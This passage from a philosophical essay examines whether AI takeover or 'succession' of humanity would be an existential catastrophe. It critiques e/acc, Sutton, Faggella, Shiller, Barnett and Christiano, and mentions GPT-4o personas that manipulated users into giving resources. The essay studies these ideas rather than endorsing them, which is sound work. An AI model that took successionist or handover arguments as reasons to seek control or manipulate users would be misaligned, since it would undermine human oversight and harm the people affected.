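| 90% | 30 | 33% | 90 |

A takeover counts as an existential catastrophe at the lower threshold when it is unlikely, but not when it is 90% likely, even though it does the same damage in both cases. At 90%, preventing the takeover counts as a eucatastrophe instead. Anyone using the definition to judge a loss of control should therefore compare the future after a loss of control (20) to the future without one (120). Otherwise, an AI-run world will look less catastrophic as it becomes more likely.

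### Definitions that require human agency

A different kind of definition counts the permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe by itself. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) describes existential catastrophe as the point at which humanity loses control over its future "in an absolute sense". It takes the concept from writers who define it by lost potential, and treats the two definitions as equivalent.

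Stix and colleagues' evidence has little to do with prosperous worlds. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which humans lose control of AI, 12 of them detailed enough to estimate the economic damage. The most severe all end in human extinction. They counted only scenarios with bad outcomes, and left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain. Because they measure severity by economic damage, they would have trouble placing the opening example, where output has grown a hundredfold, on their scale.

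*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* directly addresses the prosperous case by listing permanent human disempowerment as an existential endpoint, alongside extinction and irreversible collapse. It distinguishes how much influence humans have at a given time from whether they have lost it permanently. The first is $H_{\text{agency}}(t)$, which runs from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). The second involves $Q_{\text{agency}}$, the probability that humans avoid permanent loss of agency, given that some dangerous process is under way.

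If a society handed nearly all its decisions to AI systems for ten years but could reliably end the arrangement, $H_{\text{agency}}$ would be low during those years and $Q_{\text{agency}}$ would be high. $H_{\text{agency}}$ would be high and $Q_{\text{agency}}$ low in a society that still made most of its own decisions while dismantling every means of reversing an upcoming handover. A low value of either measure doesn't prove that the catastrophe has happened, because a low $Q_{\text{agency}}$ is a forecast and people might regain influence even after a long period without it.

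The paper is less clear about whether permanent loss of agency is enough. Its formal definition counts every such loss as an existential outcome, but elsewhere the paper also requires that the loss curtail humanity's potential. It says that applying this requirement involves moral judgments about which kinds of influence matter. It also says that the verdict on human extinction would need revising if successors could carry on what matters about humanity's future. The verdict on disempowerment could need revising for the same reason, since it is hard to see why AI successors might preserve humanity's potential after every human has died but couldn't while humans are alive and well.

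### Is the question settled by definition?

Critics can fairly object that agency-based definitions make the answer too easy. Suppose someone argues that existential catastrophes are among the worst things that could happen, that permanent loss of human agency is an existential catastrophe, and that it is therefore among the worst things that could happen. The first claim is plausible if "existential catastrophe" means an enormous loss of value, but the second is true by definition only if it means a loss of agency. Because the argument uses the term in two senses, it gives no reason to think that an AI-run world would be bad. Kulveit and colleagues' claim that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe therefore also needs a separate argument about value.

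Defenders of a descriptive standard can reply that it is useful to people who disagree about value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested something like this to Greaves, who also notes that some scientific settings discourage evaluative language. A successionist and someone who dreads AI rule might agree on whether voters could still stop a construction programme, and on whether anyone could restore that ability once it was gone, even if they never agree on how much value an AI-run world contains.

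Greaves isn't convinced that this favours a descriptive definition. Such a definition lets people agree about which events are existential catastrophes even if they disagree about how bad those events are. If the definition is evaluative, they agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about which events qualify. She doubts that either is clearly better for discussion, and suggests keeping the evaluative concept while studying particular events, such as AI lock-in, in descriptive terms.

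Agency-based definitions are also less descriptive than they seem. Extinction is fairly easy to recognise, but people who agree on exactly what humans in the opening example can and can't decide might still disagree about whether those humans have "meaningful" influence. We can also keep the useful part of the standard without the word "catastrophe", because "permanent disempowerment" describes the same event without implying that it is terrible.

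A better defence of the stronger word starts from Greaves's point that people can reasonably replace evaluative terms with a description of the cases they believe matter most. Someone who thinks humans would almost never get a good future after permanently losing control might define catastrophe by loss of control, as a practical shortcut. In the numerical example, this person thinks $p$ is tiny. That belief about AI systems could be wrong, and if $p$ is high, the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

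Someone who thinks control matters for its own sake doesn't need an agency-based definition either, because the expected-value definition can count control as part of the value of the future. Suppose human control is worth a further 60, which raises the present expected future from 100 to 160. At the lower threshold, the takeover is then a catastrophe if $p$ is below about 0.52 instead of 0.31. Even if the AI systems were certain to build the future worth 150, losing control would make things slightly worse, but a loss of 10 out of 160 is far too small to be an existential catastrophe. For the loss to be one at the 50% threshold, control would have to be worth more than 200, over twice as much as everything else in the human future.

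## The argument that more intelligence is good whoever holds it

In the numerical example of a takeover, the verdict depends on how likely AI systems are to build a good future and on how good that future could be. Successionists are optimistic about both. Some think that a sufficiently intelligent AI would make good use of the universe whatever its makers intended, so humans should hand the universe over to it, or at least not fight to keep it.

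This optimism combines four claims that people often treat as one: that nature tends towards greater intelligence and we should further that tendency, that it doesn't matter morally whether a mind runs on neurons or chips, that greater intelligence leads to better values, and that it brings consciousness with it. Each could be true even if the others were false. For example, someone might believe that a conscious machine would matter as much as a human and still expect the machines we build to be cruel or to feel nothing.

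### The will of the universe

The claim about nature comes mainly from effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that appeared in 2022 and whose supporters want AI to advance as fast as possible. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, calls it a "meta-religion", according to Sigal Samuel's Vox report, *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published under his online pseudonym, Beff Jezos, gives the movement's reasoning from physics.

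The argument starts from dissipative adaptation, an idea of the physicist Jeremy England. Living things take in free energy (energy that can do work) and release it as heat, which increases entropy (roughly, disorder). According to the notes, the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at this. On this view, life replicates because more living things can use more energy, and evolution is a special case of the same tendency. Intelligence develops because it helps living things find resources, and consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold.

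The notes then turn from organisms to societies, describing firms and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism, in this account, is also a form of intelligence, because it sends resources to the meta-organisms that are useful to civilisation as a whole. Regulators, the notes argue, work from crude models of a chaotic system and suppress the variety it needs to adapt. The notes conclude that people should speed this process up instead of trying to steer it, and call this following the "will of the universe". Most free energy lies beyond the solar system, and the notes hold that intelligence can reach it only by moving into non-biological bodies. They treat wanting the future to belong to improved humans as a mistake like believing that the Sun goes round the Earth.

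The point about regulators is the most plausible part of the argument, and it doesn't depend on thermodynamics. Markets often use scattered knowledge better than a central planner could. But that is an argument about how to get people what they want, and it works because people are the customers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about gradual disempowerment, a market could keep adapting effectively even after it stopped serving people.

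The notes also appeal to a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher, which links the growth of average fitness to how much fitness varies. "Fitness" here means only the number of offspring. Suppose half the organisms in a population leave one offspring each and the other half leave three, so the average is 2. If offspring resemble their parents, three-quarters of the next generation will be the kind that leaves three, and the average will rise to 2.5. A more contagious virus spreads in the same way, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that whatever reproduces most will be good for anyone else.

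### What the physics predicts

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a detailed critique of the physical claim, finds no mistake in England's derivation but argues that it can't support the conclusions that e/acc draws. The derivation builds on a 1999 result by the physicist Gavin Crooks about how likely a process is to run backwards. In suitable units,

$$\frac{P(\text{forwards})}{P(\text{backwards})} = e^{\Delta S}$$

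where $\Delta S$ is the entropy that the process releases into its surroundings. With 10 units of entropy, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. Billiard balls that have rolled to a stop release vastly more than that, so nobody ever sees them start up again by themselves.

England uses this to compare two states, $B$ and $C$, that a system might reach from the same starting point $A$. His result has four terms:

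$$\ln\frac{P(A\to B)}{P(A\to C)} = \text{equilibrium} + \text{reversal} + \text{dissipation} + \text{consistency}$$

Positive terms favour $B$. One term is positive if $B$ is closer than $C$ to thermal equilibrium with its surroundings, another if it is easier to return to $A$ from $B$ than from $C$, a third if the paths to $B$ dissipate more energy on average, and the fourth if they do so more consistently. The e/acc argument relies on the average dissipation term alone. But if that term favours $B$ by 5 and the other three together favour $C$ by 8, the total is −3, and $B$ is about a twentieth as likely as $C$. Working out the other terms for a real planet would require knowing its chemistry and biology in so much detail that the equation would add little.

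The dissipation term may not favour life anyway. Sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on a tree or on bare soil, although the tree uses the energy along the way. A dark forest absorbs more light than pale sand, but so does asphalt. Mercury has no life, yet it receives roughly 0.7 to 1.5 times as much sunlight in total as the Earth, because it is closer to the Sun, though much smaller.

The theory applies to systems that exchange heat with their surroundings and receive usable energy from outside. The Earth is one, and so are most parts of the universe that anyone might want to study. As far as anyone knows, the universe as a whole isn't, so the theory doesn't say where the universe is heading. And if the universe did have a taste for entropy, life would be a poor way of satisfying it, because black holes contain more than $10^{20}$ times as much entropy as all the stars. A black hole's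 entropy grows with the square of its mass, so dropping a mass $m$ into a black hole of mass $M$ adds an amount proportional to

$$(M+m)^2 - M^2 \approx 2Mm$$

Collapsing matter into a black hole as heavy as a star produces far more entropy than bacteria could by feeding on the same matter until it ran out, so if producing more entropy is better, the best thing to do with a civilisation is to throw it into a black hole.

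Verdon could reply that he wants civilisation to do something useful with the energy, and the wording of the notes does change. At the start, matter converts free energy into "entropy", but in the later passage on the will of the universe, civilisation converts it into "utility". England's theory is only about entropy, and nobody can measure utility without deciding whose preferences count, which was also the difficulty with optimisation power.

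### From what happens to what should happen

Even if physics favoured greater intelligence, it wouldn't follow that people should help bring it about. In the critique's example, infant death was also natural, and people were right to resist it. A commenter on the notes imagines a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines on the grounds that the will of the universe is for the nutrients in her body to return to the soil.

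The appeal to nature also makes it hard to see why anyone's help is needed. If the trend towards greater intelligence were as inescapable as gravity, e/acc's supporters would have nothing to do. But if people can slow the trend down, they need some reason not to.

On a more charitable reading, Verdon already values intelligence and consciousness and uses physics only to work out how to preserve them. The notes do speak of spreading "the light of consciousness/intelligence" to the stars. This reading avoids deriving values from physics, but it makes the conclusion depend on what the successors are like. If consciousness is what matters, a process that rewards whatever spreads fastest is a risky way to promote it, because the fastest spreader might be a paperclip-making machine that isn't conscious.

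### Four thinkers on AI successors

Other people who welcome successors are more specific about which ones. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children", which was also the title of his 1988 book. The thought that they might displace us alarmed him less than it did others, because he considered them "ourselves in more potent form" (quoted in Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism*). In his 1999 book *Robot*, he concluded that humans should give these machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

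The comparison with children explains why a good future needn't contain people exactly like us. Most parents expect their children to outlive them and to disagree with them about many things, and don't see this as a defeat. But children inherit much of their parents' nature without anyone having to design it, and they grow up among people who can restrain them. An AI will share that nature only if its training instills it, and people will be able to restrain the AI only if they keep some power. When Moravec uses the phrase "in our image and likeness", he therefore assumes that developers can instill human nature in an AI, which they have yet to do.

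Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training an AI by rewarding it), also compares AI systems to children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him asking whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Parents wouldn't want that button, but they do want to be able to stop a child from hurting someone, and societies keep the power to imprison adults. Sutton also said that there was nothing sacred about human DNA, and that humanity's end would be acceptable if humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. That condition makes his view less extreme than it sounds, because someone who dreads AI rule could accept the view and deny that the condition will ever be met.

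Sutton gave a four-step argument for succession in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that humanity has no unified view of how the world should be run and nobody to impose one, that researchers will eventually understand how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power. He concludes that power will pass to AI or to AI-enhanced humans, and thinks we can choose whether to feel proud or horrified.

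The last step is the most doubtful. The most intelligent people don't run the world now, because power also depends on numbers, wealth and law. These might matter less if the gap in intelligence were as wide as the one between humans and chimpanzees. But even if succession is certain in the long run, its timing and the character of the successors may not be. People who expect to be replaced still have good reason to care about what replaces them, and whether pride is the right response depends on what the successors are like.

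Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, is mainly concerned with what the successor is like. On the page for *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, he says his podcast asks how people should "define and create a worthy successor", meaning an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it, instead of humanity, decide the future of life. His two main criteria are that it be conscious and that it be autopoietic, meaning that it keeps developing itself and creating new kinds of experience and value. He says it should expand "potentia", which Shapiro (2026), in *"AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor."*, describes as something like the spark of life.

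By these criteria, a takeover would be a disaster if the AI were unconscious or replayed a single experience forever. But the criteria don't require kindness, so a conscious, inventive AI might meet them and develop endlessly while treating humans or other AI systems with great cruelty. Faggella could say that such an AI wouldn't be morally valuable, but that would make moral value a third requirement, and probably the hardest to test.

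The philosopher Derek Shiller gives the most careful argument for replacing humans with artificial beings in "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017). He argues that if we can make the world much better for future generations while sacrificing fairly little ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do it. In his view, if we could one day create artificial beings with whatever physical and mental traits we chose, we could give them much better lives than human ones. He concludes that we should then arrange our own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to them.

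People can dispute the claim that little would be lost. If humanity ended because people stopped having children, nobody would have to die early, but many would give up something they care about more than almost anything else. The argument also depends on humans and artificial beings competing for the same resources. If AI systems could live on the energy of other stars, they would lose very little by leaving the Earth to humans.

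Shiller's argument doesn't support a takeover by systems with unknown goals, because it assumes that the creators choose their successors' traits. To follow it, humans would have to keep control until they knew how to give AI systems the traits they wanted, and then give up control on purpose.

### Does greater intelligence bring better values?

Successionists who would welcome any sufficiently intelligent AI need a reason to think its values would be good. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis doesn't rule this out, because it is only the claim that an AI of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal, not a claim about which goals are likely.

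One reason for optimism comes from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If there are moral truths, a mind much better than ours at physics and mathematics might be better at ethics too. Humans may be an example of intelligence improving ethics. Reasoning helped to persuade people that slavery was wrong, and humans are the only animals that argue about the welfare of other species.

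Greater intelligence guarantees a good outcome only if four things are true: moral truths exist, intelligent systems discover them, the discovery changes what the systems do, and we have reason to welcome what morality requires. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. If this were the only way for an AI to end up with good goals, the takeover in the earlier example would leave a future worth about 64, compared with 100 without it. Even on these generous assumptions, the takeover would lose about 36% of the future's value, which is a heavy loss but below the 50% threshold for a catastrophe.

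The step from discovery to action is probably the weakest. People can understand an argument against factory farming and still eat cheap chicken, and human intelligence also made factory farming possible. When moral reasoning does change people's behaviour, it usually builds on sympathy they already have, which an AI may lack. Some moral realists think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have some motivation not to do it. But this could just mean that an AI without that motivation is not making sincere moral judgments, which would not make it any safer.

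Convergence on moral truth could make an AI's values better without making them any closer to ours. If moral truth required our replacement, an AI that followed it would do what opponents of successionism fear, and a moral realist would have to say that those opponents were wrong to object.

Another reason for optimism doesn't need moral truths. Agents who cooperate often do better than agents who cheat, so successful minds might come to value fairness. The theory of repeated games shows when this works. Suppose an AI gets $R$ a year from cooperating with humans and $T$ in a year when it cheats them, after which they never cooperate with it again and it gets $P$ a year. If it values each year's gains at a fraction $\delta$ of the previous year's, cooperation pays when

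$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

With $T = 5$, $R = 3$ and $P = 1$, cooperation pays if $\delta$ is at least 0.5, which a fairly patient agent would satisfy. But if humans have become so weak that the AI would still get 4 each year after cheating them, $\delta$ would have to be at least 2. Since $\delta$ can't be more than 1, cooperation wouldn't pay however patient the AI was.

This argument therefore fails when humans most need it, after they have lost the power to respond. AI systems might also be fair to each other and leave humans out. The remaining hope is that AI systems would keep cooperating with humans out of habit. Human compassion probably evolved among people who needed each other, yet many people extend it to animals that could never repay them. AI systems that learn to cooperate while humans are still powerful could likewise continue afterward. But that would result from their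 training and history, and greater intelligence alone wouldn't ensure it.

It would also be hard to tell whether an AI had better values or was just good at arguing for the ones it had. Kulveit points out that some personas of GPT-4o persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, and few people would want GPT-4o to run the future. More capable systems will be more persuasive, so winning moral arguments will become a worse test of moral insight, while more will depend on judging an AI's values correctly.

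### Does it bring consciousness?

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* links consciousness to a threshold of intelligence. It also claims that nobody needs to worry about "zombies", intelligent systems that feel nothing, because conscious systems would outcompete them.

In philosophy, a zombie is usually a being that behaves exactly like a conscious one but has no experiences. Competition couldn't eliminate such beings, because they would do everything just as well. The claim in the notes must therefore be that unconscious systems would be less capable. That could be true, but it needs an example of a useful task that only a conscious mind can perform, and the notes don't give one. Evolution may have produced consciousness because it was the easiest way for brains to do certain things, but machines might do those things without it, just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings.

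Evidence about whether AI systems are conscious bears on what an AI-run future would be worth, but even if they were certain to be conscious, their lives might not be good. Natural selection relies heavily on pain and fear. If competition shaped AI minds in a similar way, it might fill the universe with beings that worked hard and suffered, which could be much worse than an empty universe.

### Impartiality about substrate

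In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. The accusation relies on an attractive principle: if a machine could feel the same pain as a human, it seems arbitrary to care less about that pain because it occurs in silicon. People who favoured their own race or sex made a similar mistake.

But this principle still allows us to judge a mind by what it wants, though not by what it runs on. Voters who reject a candidate of another race because he plans to start a war aren't prejudiced. Similarly, someone can oppose rule by a paperclip maximiser because of its goal without objecting to silicon minds. Impartiality also requires counting the interests of people alive now. Most of them don't want to be replaced, and giving their wishes the same weight as anyone else's can't be prejudice.

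A successionist can reply that humans ten thousand years from now might have values as strange to us as those of any AI. If so, preferring them just because they are our descendants looks like favouritism. This is a good objection to people who care only about ancestry. Others prefer human descendants because they expect human values to be less likely to change abruptly, since each generation learns from the one before and has a similar brain. That expectation could be wrong, and an AI raised on human culture might have values closer to ours than those of humans after ten thousand years of drift.

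In her Vox report, Samuel objects to the very search for a cosmic point of view. She argues that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". This is a reason for humans to stand up for themselves, but an AI that could feel would be valuable to itself too, and the argument doesn't help to decide a conflict between two groups that are each valuable to themselves.

### Who holds these views

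Samuel attended an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor that Faggella organised at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Other attendees included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that influence US AI policy. One researcher from a major AI company told her that it would be fine if humans didn't survive, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. A biologist wanted humans to merge with AI and expected only a select group to make it through the change.

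She concludes that successionism is not a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. The guest list is better evidence that the view is influential than that many people hold it. When Brad Carson, a former congressman, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Some of her other evidence is thin. She cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, telling Verdon online that "you cannot outaccelerate me", which sounds more like a boast about speed than a wish for humans to be replaced.

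Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, counts Altman as one of many people in the industry who want to merge with machines or upload their minds to computers, rather than as a successionist. Torres argues that merging or uploading would also end in human extinction, since the posthumans would have no use for ordinary people, and calls both groups "pro-extinctionist". The prediction may be right, but it isn't evidence of what these people want. Someone who hopes to upload their own mind may sincerely expect everyone else to be free to stay as they are.

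Musk's position has become less clear. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took this to mean that AI should replace us. Musk didn't say that, and humans could send AI to the stars while remaining on Earth themselves. But he did describe humanity's success in terms of the superintelligence that comes after it.

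A milder view seems to be more common. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes conversations in San Francisco soon after she moved there. She had overheard people say that it would be acceptable for humans to disappear if something better replaced them, but didn't think this view was common. She much more often heard people hope for a "handover", in which humans survive in comfort while a benevolent AI directs civilisation. Unlike a successionist, who would welcome losing control, one employee of a large AI company told her that a handover wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed and that it was better than everyone dying.

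Some AI safety researchers oppose the handover view. *Being Against Handoverism* reports that Jan Leike rejects it and that Boaz Barak wants humans to keep control by using AI to monitor AI. None of these accounts measures how many people hold each view. Teslo had lived in the city for three weeks, and Samuel was reporting from an event for people interested in the idea.

### Why the idea spreads

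Kulveit thinks successionism spreads because it relieves a painful conflict. Most people who work on AI capabilities have heard the argument that AI could end in disaster, but they want to think of themselves as good. Many feel sad that machines may make human achievements irrelevant, and they don't want to be on the losing side of history. They have also learned to associate technological progress with better lives. An ideology in which AI is humanity's rightful heir resolves all of this by treating the people building AI as heroes and the loss of the human world as a success.

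He expects such an ideology to form from ideas that are already popular. People can draw on disgust at human cruelty, moral campaigns against racism and for animals, the comparison with children, or the belief that history has a direction. AI systems may also spread some of these ideas. Chatbot personas that claim to be conscious can win users' protection and attention, which helps the personas persist, although companies also train their models to deny being conscious.

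This account is plausible, but Kulveit offers no data on why particular people became successionists, and he sets aside whether they are right. The origin of a belief can't refute it, since someone might come to believe a true theorem only because it made them feel clever. But the account can make other people's agreement weaker evidence for the view. If pressures in the industry would make a fifth of its researchers successionists whether or not the view was true, finding that a fifth of them hold it is no evidence either way.

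A commenter on Kulveit's post objects that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a similar post about people who fear AI. Kulveit agrees that he has overlapping concerns about those who expect doom. Humans also have an obvious motive to believe they are irreplaceable, and that probably affects what they find convincing.

Kulveit answers the arguments in an appendix. His most useful point is that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might happen one day and might even be desirable, then act as if they had established the much bolder claim that the forms we are likely to get if we do nothing to prevent them would be good. Shiller's argument and Faggella's criteria support only the modest claim. The bolder one depends on greater intelligence bringing good values with it, or on competition selecting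 for them. Kulveit would rather humanity became much wiser, individually and collectively, before considering whether to hand over control. A successionist who cares about the quality of the successor could accept that order too, unless waiting made a good succession less likely.

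## What an AI-run future would be worth under different moral views

People who agree about what AI systems would do with the world can still disagree about how good the result would be, because they disagree about whose lives count. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett calls the preference for human values over AI values "largely arbitrary and baseless" from an impartial moral perspective (*Matthew Barnett's Shortform*). He rejects many humans' values but still respects their autonomy and legal rights, and he would treat an advanced AI the same way.

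In 2024 Barnett also worked through what three moral views imply about AI that doesn't share human preferences.

| Moral view | Value of aligning AI | Value of delaying AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total utilitarianism: maximise the sum of well-being, whoever has it | Unclear, plausibly about zero | Unclear, plausibly about zero if the delay is for alignment |
| Concern for the human species: humanity should survive | Clearly positive | Clearly positive if AI poses any real risk to the species |
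| Concern for people now alive | Clearly positive | Probably negative if the chance of extinction or something as bad is below one in three |

### Why a total utilitarian might not mind

Total utilitarianism doesn't favour human preferences over anyone else's. Barnett reasons that AI systems will satisfy preferences whether or not those preferences match ours, so alignment has no obvious value on this view. Alignment would have value if unaligned systems were less likely to have lives that count morally, or to create other beings whose lives count.

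Barnett doubts both. A civilisation of paperclip makers could be conscious and enjoy its work, though people who expect a worthless future often picture a paperclip maximiser that feels nothing. He doesn't think wanting a paperclip is much less worthy than wanting a luxury watch. He also expects developers to train aligned and unaligned systems on much the same human writing, so a failure of alignment needn't make a system's mind more alien.

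Few humans are total utilitarians about creating other beings. Apart from having children, people mostly create conscious beings to use them, as on farms. Most people would rather preserve a wilderness than cover it with data centres full of happy digital minds. Barnett also expects people who grow rich from aligned AI to spend most of the money on themselves and their families. An AI that shared our moral concepts but not these preferences might produce more well-being than we would.

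One critic, who works on AI safety, replied that Barnett was wrong about where most of the value would come from. The critic expects almost all of it to come from people deliberately trying to create good lives, because computing power used for that purpose could produce far more well-being than computing power used for ordinary work. If it produced 1,000 times as much per unit, and humans devoted 1 unit in 100 to creating good lives, the total would be 1,000 + 99 = 1,099, with 91% coming from that one unit. An AI civilisation that enjoyed its work but never aimed at good lives would produce only 100 from the same 100 units. The critic thinks the altruists might even buy most of the computing power cheaply, if everyone else preferred to compete for status goods such as land on Earth.

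Barnett answered that a selfish AI might give itself intensely good experiences, which would count as much as if an altruist had created them. That is correct on the utilitarian view, but the critic pointed out that selfish agents have little reason to create many more beings like themselves. The value of an AI-run future on this view then depends on whether unaligned systems would want a large population of happy minds, and nobody has much evidence about that.

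Another critic used a simple model. Suppose a million value systems are compatible with the moral concepts that humans and AI share, and humans hold 1,000 of them, including total utilitarianism. An AI aligned with humanity that weights these equally gives total utilitarianism a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI holds $S$ of the million, drawn at random. It has a chance of $S/1{,}000{,}000$ of including total utilitarianism, and gives it a weight of $1/S$ if it does, so the expected weight is

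$$\frac{S}{1{,}000{,}000}\times\frac{1}{S}=\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

The aligned AI does a thousand times better, simply because some humans are already known to hold the view.

Barnett rejects the random draw because he thinks creating good experiences is a simple idea that many conscious minds would reach independently. The critic replied that humans become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and sympathise with others, and an AI might lack any of these. Barnett had also suggested that AI systems might lack the human intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism. But they might equally lack the intuitions that support it, and an AI with neither wouldn't be a utilitarian. The critic's argument is stronger, although his model gives a ratio of exactly 1,000 only because he chose round numbers.

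Part of the dispute was about the word "unaligned". Barnett used it to mean the systems developers would actually build, after extensive training to make them kind. The critic thought such systems might be fairly well aligned, in which case he would probably agree with Barnett about the outcome.

A total utilitarian who is unsure has another reason to keep humans in charge for now, because humans could hand over control later if AI successors looked better. Barnett objects that this option is valuable only if humans would use it well. He adds that during the wait, the people now alive will die and a new generation with somewhat different values will replace them. Both points reduce the value of waiting but don't eliminate it, since a handover to AI might be permanent and a delay need not be.

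### The species and the people now alive

Someone who cares about the human species for its own sake will accept large sacrifices to protect it. In Barnett's example, such a person would delay a cure for ageing by 100 years, even though billions of people would die in the meantime, to make extinction one percentage point less likely. Barnett rejects this view because he sees no reason to value a biological category over the individuals in it. Under this view, any takeover that kills everyone is wrong, but there is much less reason to object to the opening example, in which there are as many humans as today, unless the AI systems might later let them die out.

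Concern for people now alive gives a different answer, because those people will die anyway without better medicine and could gain a lot from growth. Barnett relies on a model by the economist Chad Jones, which weighs extinction against higher consumption. In a simplified version, the rest of a person's life at today's consumption is worth 6, and death is worth 0. If consumption rises by a factor of $c$, the value of that life becomes $u(c)$, and the highest risk of death worth accepting in return is

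$$\delta^* = 1-\frac{6}{u(c)}$$

The shape of $u$ matters a great deal. With logarithmic utility, $u(c) = 6 + \ln c$, the value of a life rises without limit as people get richer. On a more cautious assumption, $u(c) = 7 - 1/c$, no amount of wealth can raise the value of a life above 7.

| Rise in people's own consumption | Highest acceptable risk, logarithmic | Highest acceptable risk, cautious |
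| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7-fold | 8% | 6% |
| 100-fold | 43% | 14% |
| Without limit | Approaches 100% | 14% |

People got the 1.7-fold gain in the earlier example, when output grew a hundredfold. Economic growth can justify a large gamble for people now alive only if they receive the gains. Longer lives change the result more than wealth does. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years at today's consumption, their lives would be worth 12, and a risk of up to 50% would be acceptable even on the cautious assumption.

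These numbers are invented, and the prospect of much longer lives is speculative. Barnett replies that the danger is speculative too, and that both depend on AI becoming very powerful. A commenter doubts that the danger depends on this, since a fairly weak system connected to nuclear weapons could kill billions of people without being able to cure anything.

### Christiano's good successors

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, an essay on his question, says such an AI might have value "even by our lights". Christiano distinguishes being a moral patient, for example because the AI can suffer, from being a good successor, which means having preferences whose satisfaction we would regard as good. People often confuse these two properties.

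Whether an AI would be a good successor to humanity doesn't depend on whether it is a moral patient, meaning that its own interests count. A conscious paperclip maximiser would be a moral patient but a terrible successor, while a system that felt nothing would be a good successor if it filled the galaxy with flourishing people and animals. Christiano thinks being a good successor matters far more for the long-term future than being a moral patient, because an AI's preferences would shape everything that came after it, whereas its experiences might be a tiny part of that future.

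Christiano is therefore much less hopeful than Barnett about value that arises by accident. If an AI's goal were to make some kind of object, and those objects happened to be conscious and happy, he would still expect the value to be negligible, because nobody would have designed them to have good lives. He also distrusts the comparison between AI systems and children. He argues that companies are just as good a comparison, and that an automated PepsiCo that spread through the universe maximising its equivalent of profit would be a poor successor.

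Christiano describes a deliberately implausible way to make a good successor. Humans would simulate the Earth and rerun evolution until it produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then show its members the real world and hand it over to them. Before doing so, humans could observe the simulated civilisations and choose one that seemed kind. Because its members would run on computers, they could think perhaps a thousand times faster than we do and would soon overtake us.

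The argument for handing over the world to strangers is a version of the golden rule. If many civilisations face the same choice, each does better under a policy of trusting those that would have done the same. Christiano suggests letting the simulated people out with whatever probability we think they would have let others out. Commenters on the essay pointed out that trusting a civilisation that trusts everybody is no better than trusting one picked at random, because it could hand control to anyone. Predicting what the simulated people would do with real power would also require understanding an alien society in great depth, which might be as hard as aligning an AI.

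A good successor in this sense would have to share some of our values, or we wouldn't be glad to see its preferences satisfied. One commenter concluded that it would therefore be aligned, but Christiano uses "aligned" for an AI that tries to do what its operator wants, and the simulated civilisation wouldn't be trying to do that. The objection does show that nobody can identify a good successor without deciding which human values it must share. Someone might insist on kindness and honesty, for example, but not on an interest in music.

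Christiano called this his best guess at the most important question in moral philosophy, since most others can wait until people have solved alignment. A wrong answer could do great harm. One reader pointed out that if other intelligent life might arise in the part of the universe we can reach, a morally worthless AI that spread everywhere would be worse than a nuclear war that destroyed only us, because it would take up room that other life could have used.

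### Would anyone be there to enjoy it?

*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) defines consciousness as the capacity for subjective experience, such as the experience of seeing red, and sentience as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. According to the paper, the standard view is that a being has moral status because it can suffer.

Hedonistic utilitarians count only pleasant and unpleasant experiences, so for them an AI civilisation without sentience would be worth nothing, however much it discovered. Preference utilitarians count the satisfaction of preferences, and Barnett thinks that on their view it should hardly matter whether the AI is conscious. This makes it suspiciously easy for an AI-run future to be valuable. If a chess program has a preference for winning, running a trillion copies of it against weak opponents could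 improve the world enormously. A preference utilitarian could reply that preferences count only if the being that has them cares about the result, but it is hard to explain that kind of caring without appealing to consciousness.

Whether a machine could be conscious depends partly on whether consciousness needs a living body. Fernandez and colleagues lean towards substrate neutrality, the view that it doesn't matter what a mind is made of. Barnett points out that humans and octopuses both seem conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a very simple worm that lived more than 500 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in both lines, intelligent agents may often develop it.

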